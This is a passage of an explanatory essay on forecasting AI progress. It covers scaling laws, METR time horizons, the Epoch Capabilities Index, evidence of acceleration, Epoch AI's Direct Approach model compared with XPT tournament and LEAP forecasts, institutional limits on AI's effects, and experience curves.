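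On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two points of 98%. This standard is looser than it seems, because at 96%, twice as many models as intended would have beaten the curve. On difficult mathematics problems, the curve kept rising over time. Accounting for compute helped only moderately, reducing the average calibration error from 3.6 points with a fixed ceiling to 2.2 with the curve. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so their results show how long such a curve stays valid, but not how far it can be extended beyond that range.

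### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining, and for long reasoning when people use the model. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore have very different abilities. Next-token error mostly measures the results of pretraining.

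In Zhang and colleagues' data, models that had only been through pretraining already scored close to the best that further training achieved on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge. They scored far below the best further-trained models on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Forecasts based on pretraining compute alone should therefore be more accurate for knowledge tests than for mathematics, where the curve also moved most.

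Researchers have begun to fit separate scaling laws for compute used at run time. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how success depends on the number of independent attempts at a question. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the correct answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming problems helped more when the model had more training compute. Their formula combining training compute and number of attempts had an average error of 2.8 points on larger runs and larger numbers of attempts. The number of attempts doesn't measure longer reasoning within a single answer, which needs a separate law.

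Developers also train some small models for longer than usual so that they can use less compute when running them, which weakens the link between training compute and error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing error with a fixed training budget. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same error with 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much.

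Outsiders also have less information than they used to. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues could list the size and number of training tokens for five of the largest language models, from several companies. Two years later, Ruan and colleagues had no public compute figures for GPT-4 and other proprietary models. To apply a scaling law to such a model, an outsider first has to estimate its pretraining compute, and would also need to know how much compute went into reinforcement learning.

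### How far regularity supports a forecast

A scaling law predicts a model's approximate error for a given training recipe and amount of compute. The forecaster still has to predict the compute budget, and forecasts of future budgets differ widely. A new technique that reaches the same error with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the budget, but the scaling law doesn't predict when anyone will find one.

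Developers may also run short of text. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 14 trillion tokens can't have an error below 1.850, however large it is. Hoffmann and colleagues used less text than their full collection, so their formula doesn't cover training on the same text many times. Other researchers have proposed formulas for repeated text.

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may reveal little about how useful a model will be. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release and that test questions leak into training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of leaks in frontier models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence that leaks had raised the scores.

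Supporters of scaling laws can reply that regularity over so many orders of magnitude is itself evidence that the laws will continue to hold. Few relationships in economics or technology hold over a hundred-million-fold range, and extending this one by another factor of ten is a small step. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value. Some apparent failures of scaling laws also result from the methods used to look for them. Many researchers had concluded that the laws break down in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found a law in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying hundreds of training settings at each size. They could see no law with 4 or 16 settings but got an accurate one with 256.

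This is a good reason to trust forecasts of error, but a weaker reason to trust what people infer from them. Kaplan's law was extremely regular, yet its accompanying advice about model size lasted only two years. Lourie, Cho and colleagues themselves warn that small mistakes grow when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

The argument is also weaker for longer forecasts. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute increases tenfold about every 17 months. A ten-year forecast would therefore extend the curve by seven orders of magnitude, almost as far as the range over which Kaplan and colleagues first observed it.

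## Capability trends over calendar time

A capability trend, unlike a scaling law, relates the ability of the best available models to their release dates, so a forecaster can fit one without knowing any developer's compute budget. The slope combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, including spending, chips, algorithms and training methods. The trend alone therefore can't show what would happen if one of these causes stopped. A Moore-type trend has the same weakness because it combines the causes of falling costs.

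Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example, with a capability score so far above earlier ones that Anthropic seemed to have made more than eight months of normal progress in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute than the usual trend would predict, since Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress would slow again once compute growth slowed. Outsiders can't easily check this because they have no reliable compute figures for these models.

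### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known trend of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

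The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating success to task length:

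probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted numbers that differ between models. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the probability falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the probability is 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a logistic curve with a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

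The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

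Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the success curves don't use release dates. The exponential growth therefore comes from the data rather than from an assumption of the method.

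### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because they are too hard for older models and too easy for newer ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

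Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. Neither took the other's test, but a third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. These scores place the third model two units above the old model and one unit below the hard test. The new model is one unit above the hard test, so it is four units above the old model.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). It uses each model's best score on each benchmark. A single number cannot show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes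 images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability to a time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58), which explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 converts to about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. Growth of 0.55 units a year converts to a doubling time of about four months. Each additional 0.1 units of capability multiplies the horizon by 1.45, so small errors in capability become large errors in the horizon. The extrapolated horizon for October 2028 was 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

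### How the slope has changed

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues already saw signs of faster growth. Using only models from 2024 onward, they found that the time horizon doubled every 143 days, and o3 was well above the long-run trend line. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024.

In 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year under the new estimates, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached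 horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Analysts who choose a period after seeing the data can easily find one with faster growth. For a stricter test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential curve and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It used each curve to forecast from a series of past dates with only the data before each date, and mainly compared the errors over the following six months.

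Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on these three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, and they give very different long-term forecasts. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

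The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

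METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, though METR had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

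dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that another pattern also matched the data quite well. In this version, scores jumped once with the first Mythos model and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The recent slope in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope would have been about 15. After two years, the two versions would differ by about 8 points, or roughly six months of progress at the earlier rate.

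### How the fitting window changes a forecast

The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and extends it at three of METR's estimated growth rates. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2028 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 11-fold | 310 hours | May 2028 |
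| 2024 to early 2025 | 143 days | 34-fold | 930 hours | December 2027 |
| Recent models, November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 102-fold | 2,700 hours | September 2027 |

The highest forecast for 2028 is almost nine times the lowest. The statistical uncertainty in the long-run trend is much smaller. Its doubling-time interval of 166 to 240 days implies 8-fold to 21-fold growth in two years, and the other two forecasts both fall outside that range.

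The shorter window was more accurate in a rough hindcast. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes at its release in April 2025, 19 months of growth would give 13 hours at the long-run rate and 31 hours at the 2024–2025 rate. METR reported 27 hours in November 2026, so the long-run rate was off by 0.32 OOM and the 2024–2025 rate by 0.06 OOM. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks.

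Short windows are not always better, as the brief surge in AI chip sales in 2023 showed. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in the trend for those years. One solution is to publish more than one forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023, then calculates when each line reaches a working day, week, month and year. Its ranges include uncertainty from which models are in the sample, but not from which tasks METR chose.

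### Long tasks and human timings

METR's older task set has few long tasks, and METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The long-run trend would have put Opus 4.6 at 6.4 hours. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so this result alone could not show that growth had sped up.

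Adding longer tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. By the time researchers finish timing the tasks, the best models may already be able to complete most of them.

Human completion times are uncertain even for existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in its 2026 set because it had no valid times from successful attempts. Times also depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own software problems. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

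In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

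Doubling times are more robust because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. At the recent growth rate, a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) would shift the date of any milestone by about four months. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR timed faster workers on harder tasks, it would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

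Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method did. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time could flatten or steepen again on longer tasks.

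The success curve also gives little information about why models fail at longer tasks. One popular explanation is that a model has some risk of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Analysts have used the curve's shape to argue that this risk falls as the task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half the tasks of each length are hard. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to be much lower in the second hour than in the first, although it stays constant for each kind of task.

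### The lack of a natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit that means the same thing anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. The Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line and the time horizon exponentially, but Lewis considers them essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If each extra hour of horizon were an equal gain in ability, Opus 4.6's 7-hour gain over Opus 4.5 would exceed all earlier progress in AI.

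The Epoch index has equal units only if its S-shaped formula is correct for every benchmark. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate the current models, so a change in their choices can look like a change in AI progress. Lewis suggests that this could explain why both measures sped up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons lined up almost exactly with their own estimates of general ability on the tasks, and less closely with their improved estimates of the horizon, so METR's chart may partly measure something other than task length.

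These objections matter most for claims about the overall speed of AI progress, such as the claim that it has doubled. They matter less for a forecast that a model will complete half of the 100-hour tasks in a certain set by a certain date, because anyone with the tasks can check it without deciding on the right unit of capability.

### Work without quick feedback

It is harder to tell whether the trend applies to ordinary work, which often has vague goals and depends on other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks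 to vary by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November 2026 report included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

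Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. Naam converted models' Epoch index scores to 80% time horizons. For the same models, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The converted horizon for the best model in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

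Part of this gap may come from the comparison, because the longer figures were converted from another index rather than measured by METR. If the companies timed tasks by how fast their own staff work, that alone could explain a large difference, as it did for METR's contractors and maintainers.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's success curve, that higher requirement would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5.

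A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent growth rate, but they would still be useful. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have only a little more than doubled in those four months, and much of that increase could have been hidden if staff began giving the AI harder work as it improved.

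## Where the three approaches disagree, and why

Most of the quantities in the previous sections fit into one equation for the growth of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). On a logarithmic scale, that growth is a sum:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of hardware price-performance + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Each term is in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Epoch AI's recent figures for the first two are 0.54 and 0.17, and its estimate for image recognition algorithms is 0.40. The three add up to 1.11 OOM a year, or 13-fold annual growth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea of effective compute to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when developers could afford to train transformative AI.

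Moore-type trends and experience curves mainly supply the hardware term, while AI trend analysts or expert judgment supply the other two terms. A scaling law then converts effective compute into capability, and people have to judge what effects that capability will have. Forecasters who agree about growth in effective compute can therefore still disagree about how much compute a capability requires or what effects it will have.

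### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, released in May 2023, uses this equation to estimate when developers will have enough effective compute for transformative AI. Epoch AI defines transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if it were widely used. The model does not forecast adoption.

The compute requirement depends on how hard it is to tell AI-written text from an expert's. On average, each token gives a perfect judge an amount of evidence equal to the AI model's error above the floor, L − E in the Chinchilla formula. This excess error is 0.069 for the larger of the two training budgets in the section on scaling laws. To be 100 to 1 sure, the judge needs total evidence of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), which takes about 67 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that people need 53 times as much text as a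 perfect judge, or about 3,500 tokens in this example.

Epoch AI assumes that AI becomes transformative when people need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% range) to tell its scientific writing from an expert's. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Both this range and the factor of 53 draw on a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising the number of tokens people need tenfold takes between five and six orders of magnitude more compute, so the full range spans more than eleven orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI narrows this compute range because developers may find a method that takes less compute than imitating human writers. For example, it lowers a requirement of 10³² operations to 10³⁰.

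The computer then runs many simulations, each time drawing a value for every uncertain number and finding the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which this has happened by then. The model limits the cost of a training run to a small share of world output (between about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion at 2023 output) and also limits the total gain from better algorithms.

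### The tournament's growth rates

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar ran the Direct Approach model with forecasts from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in place of Epoch AI's figures for algorithmic progress, spending growth and current spending. The tournament had no directly comparable questions on hardware or the compute requirement, so Hadshar left those inputs unchanged.

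| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Spending growth a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Spending growth, OOM a year | 0.13 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Sum of the two midpoints, OOM a year | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
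| Growth over eight years, without hardware | 120,000-fold | 28-fold | 84-fold |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

After eight years, Epoch AI's growth rates give about 4,200 times (3.6 orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as the superforecasters' rates and about 1,400 times (3.2 orders of magnitude) as much as the experts'. The superforecasters' rates would take 28 years to produce the growth that Epoch AI's produce in eight.

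The ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's are 80% ranges, while the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. The forecasters weren't asked for growth rates, so Hadshar calculated the low rate from their low forecasts for an early and a late year, and the high rate from their high forecasts for the same years. This ignores the possibility that a low early value is followed by a high later one, so the tournament's ranges are probably too narrow. The spending rates are also averages for 2024 to 2050, and the forecasters may have expected faster growth at first.

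Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a related comparison with Cotra's model, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.6 years. That is 0.19 OOM a year, near the top of their range, and using it instead of the midpoint reduces the eight-year gap to 3.3 OOM.

In the simple sum, algorithms account for 2.3 orders of magnitude of the gap between Epoch AI and the superforecasters, and spending accounts for 1.3. But Hadshar found that spending growth had slightly more effect on the model's dates. One reason is that the model multiplies algorithmic progress in image recognition by a factor with a median of about 0.66, because progress toward transformative AI may be slower.

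Much of the disagreement about algorithms came from using different data. The tournament's question was about an OpenAI measurement in which the efficiency of training image-recognition models had risen 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would still have been near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI used a newer estimate of 0.40 OOM a year, published two months after the tournament closed. The gap between these two trends is larger than the gap between the superforecasters' median and the OpenAI trend they had seen.

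The forecasters did reject the trend in spending. Many started from current costs, which seemed to have stayed at about $10 million for several years, and multiplied them by a modest factor. Some argued that the trend would soon exceed the budgets of even the largest companies. One team used the Chinchilla result to argue that training runs would be smaller. It reasoned that developers would run short of text, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

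### What happened to the inputs

Epoch AI now finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. The midpoints in the table are 0.20 orders of magnitude a year for Epoch AI, 0.05 for the experts and 0.04 for the superforecasters. At 3.5-fold a year, a cost of $60 million in 2023 grows to $2.6 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's midpoint gives about $250 million for 2026, and the superforecasters' forecasts give about $41 million.

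The superforecasters did worse, but Epoch AI's extrapolation also missed by a factor of ten in three years. It used the trend for only the very largest training runs. Cottier, the analyst whose work it relied on, had also estimated growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for machine-learning systems in general between 2009 and 2022, which was much closer. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched to the broader trend and raised its range for spending growth to 146–246% a year. With this and other revisions, the model's median date moved from 2036 to 2029.

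Company accounts also show rapid growth in compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving users, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts for a single training run.

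The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was probably too low even when they gave it. Hadshar cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not yet released the model. The question covered unreleased models, but some forecasters argued for a lower forecast because the most expensive ones might be kept secret.

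The evidence on algorithms is less direct. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.40 OOM a year and Gundlach and colleagues' more recent estimate of about 0.5 OOM (3.2-fold) a year are both above the tournament's ranges. But neither measures algorithmic progress in image recognition after 2022, because the first covers the period before the tournament closed and the second concerns the cost of running language models.

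Hardware also improved faster than the superforecasters expected. They predicted that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, a fall of 0.07 OOM a year. Epoch AI's recent figure is 0.17 OOM a year. But the superforecasters' question was about the retail price of widely used processors, and AI chips have improved in ways that matter less for other work.

### The forecasters' own probabilities

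Even with the tournament's low growth rates, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the forecasters gave much lower probabilities. Restricting the tournament forecasts to people who answered this survey changes the model's figures for 2070 by only about one percentage point.

| | Superforecasters: 2050 | 2070 | 2100 | Experts: 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
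|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with their inputs | 38% | 53% | 66% | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | 20.5% | – | 74.8% | 45.5% | – | 85% |
| Cheap AI can replace all human labor, or has a comparable effect | – | 13% | – | – | 25% | – |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year | – | 3.75% | 3% | – | 16% | 10% |

Hadshar compares the model's output with the last row, the survey's definition of transformative AI. That definition is more demanding than Epoch AI's because it requires the economic growth to actually happen. Hadshar also gives forecasts of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts' probability for 2050 was close to the model's, and both groups gave higher probabilities than the model for 2100. Only 12 to 15 experts answered this question, but the result suggests that many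 forecasters expected very capable AI this century and doubted that it would cause explosive growth.

Some answers were also inconsistent. Growth of over 15% by 2070 would count as growth of over 15% by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower, but both groups' medians were. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, which may have made people less careful. Still, errors of a few points can't explain the difference between 3.75% and 53%.

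Distrust of the model could explain more of the disagreement. Suppose a superforecaster accepts the model's 53% probability of transformative AI if its assumptions are correct, and assigns zero if they are wrong. A forecast of 3.75% then implies 7% confidence in the assumptions. The same calculation for the experts gives 25%. The forecasters had good reason to distrust a compute requirement that depends so much on a staff poll. But the true requirement could also be lower than Epoch AI assumes, so uncertainty about it does not by itself justify a probability close to zero.

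Forecasters also named obstacles that the model leaves out. Some thought deep learning had limits that more compute could not overcome, and others thought AGI would require a better understanding of the human mind. Cotra had warned that her compute-based model might give dates too early in the short term, because data, testing and regulation could cause delays. In the long term, she expected its dates to be too late, because researchers might find an entirely different route to transformative AI.

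The table roughly shows how much the economic obstacles mattered. If growth of over 15% requires AI that can replace human labor, dividing the last row by the one above it gives the chance that such AI would produce that growth by 2070. The result is 29% for superforecasters and 64% for experts. Doubts about the economic effects of such AI therefore explain much of the low probability superforecasters gave to this growth, but not why they gave only a 13% chance of AI replacing labor by 2070. Bostrom may accept a lower standard for AGI, though inconsistency probably contributed too. The tournament's forecasts for AI benchmarks were too low, which is a reason to doubt its forecasts of AI capability, but nobody has yet been able to test its forecasts of AGI's effect on growth.

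### AGI dates in 2026

LEAP's experts gave a later AGI date in 2026 than the Direct Approach had given in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

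These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor. An AI system could transform scientific research without meeting this standard in law or teaching, so the definition explains some of the gap between LEAP's forecast and the Direct Approach's 2029. The cost limit probably adds little delay. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of AI performance falls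 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cost 100 times as much as human labor would meet the limit in 14 months.

Differences of belief are easier to see when two groups answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In LEAP, the two groups' dates for AGI are only three years apart, with superforecasters earlier. The two studies used different definitions and panels, but LEAP also asked the same people twice to rate AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale. Between 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap.

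The remaining disagreement seems to be about how performance on benchmarks translates to whole occupations. The median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI. A capability trend doesn't show what time horizon would amount to doing every office job, so anyone who extends the trend has to decide that themselves.

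### Institutions and the speed of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organizational change limits AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they can still expect its effects to arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

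One of their examples is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing. Anyone who extrapolated only the speed of discovery would expect patients to benefit much too soon.

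Some AI company leaders expect a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues object that such predictions often ignore the limits set by organizations and regulation, but they don't treat these limits as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. The main question is whether very capable AI would remove the bottlenecks itself or would still have to wait for people to change the rules. The essay identifies institutional change as a step that models of compute omit, but it gives no rate for that change that a forecaster could add to the equation.

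The argument fits the superforecasters' doubts about 15% growth better than it fits LEAP's date of 2050, because LEAP's definition only requires AI to be available, not widely used. Another of their claims is more relevant to that date. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Capability trends based mainly on checkable tasks could therefore give dates that are too early. But METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and a first round of tests can't show how fast the quality of AI-written papers is rising.

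### Are experience curves and scaling laws the same thing?

Wright's law and the simplest scaling laws are both power laws. For solar panels, each doubling of cumulative output lowers cost by 23%. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, each doubling of compute lowers a model's error by about 3%. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) compares an engineer planning a large language model to Wright, "with tokens in place of aircraft", and derives both kinds of curve from one model of learning.

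In the simplest version, a learner faces many possible situations and masters each one the first time it occurs. If situation k has probability pₖ, the chance that it has not occurred in t trials is (1 − pₖ)ᵗ. The chance that the next situation is unfamiliar is therefore

error = Σ pₖ × (1 − pₖ)ᵗ

With 100 equally common situations, the error falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 trials, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the error falls as a power law. For example, if the probability of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k², quadrupling the number of trials eventually halves the error.

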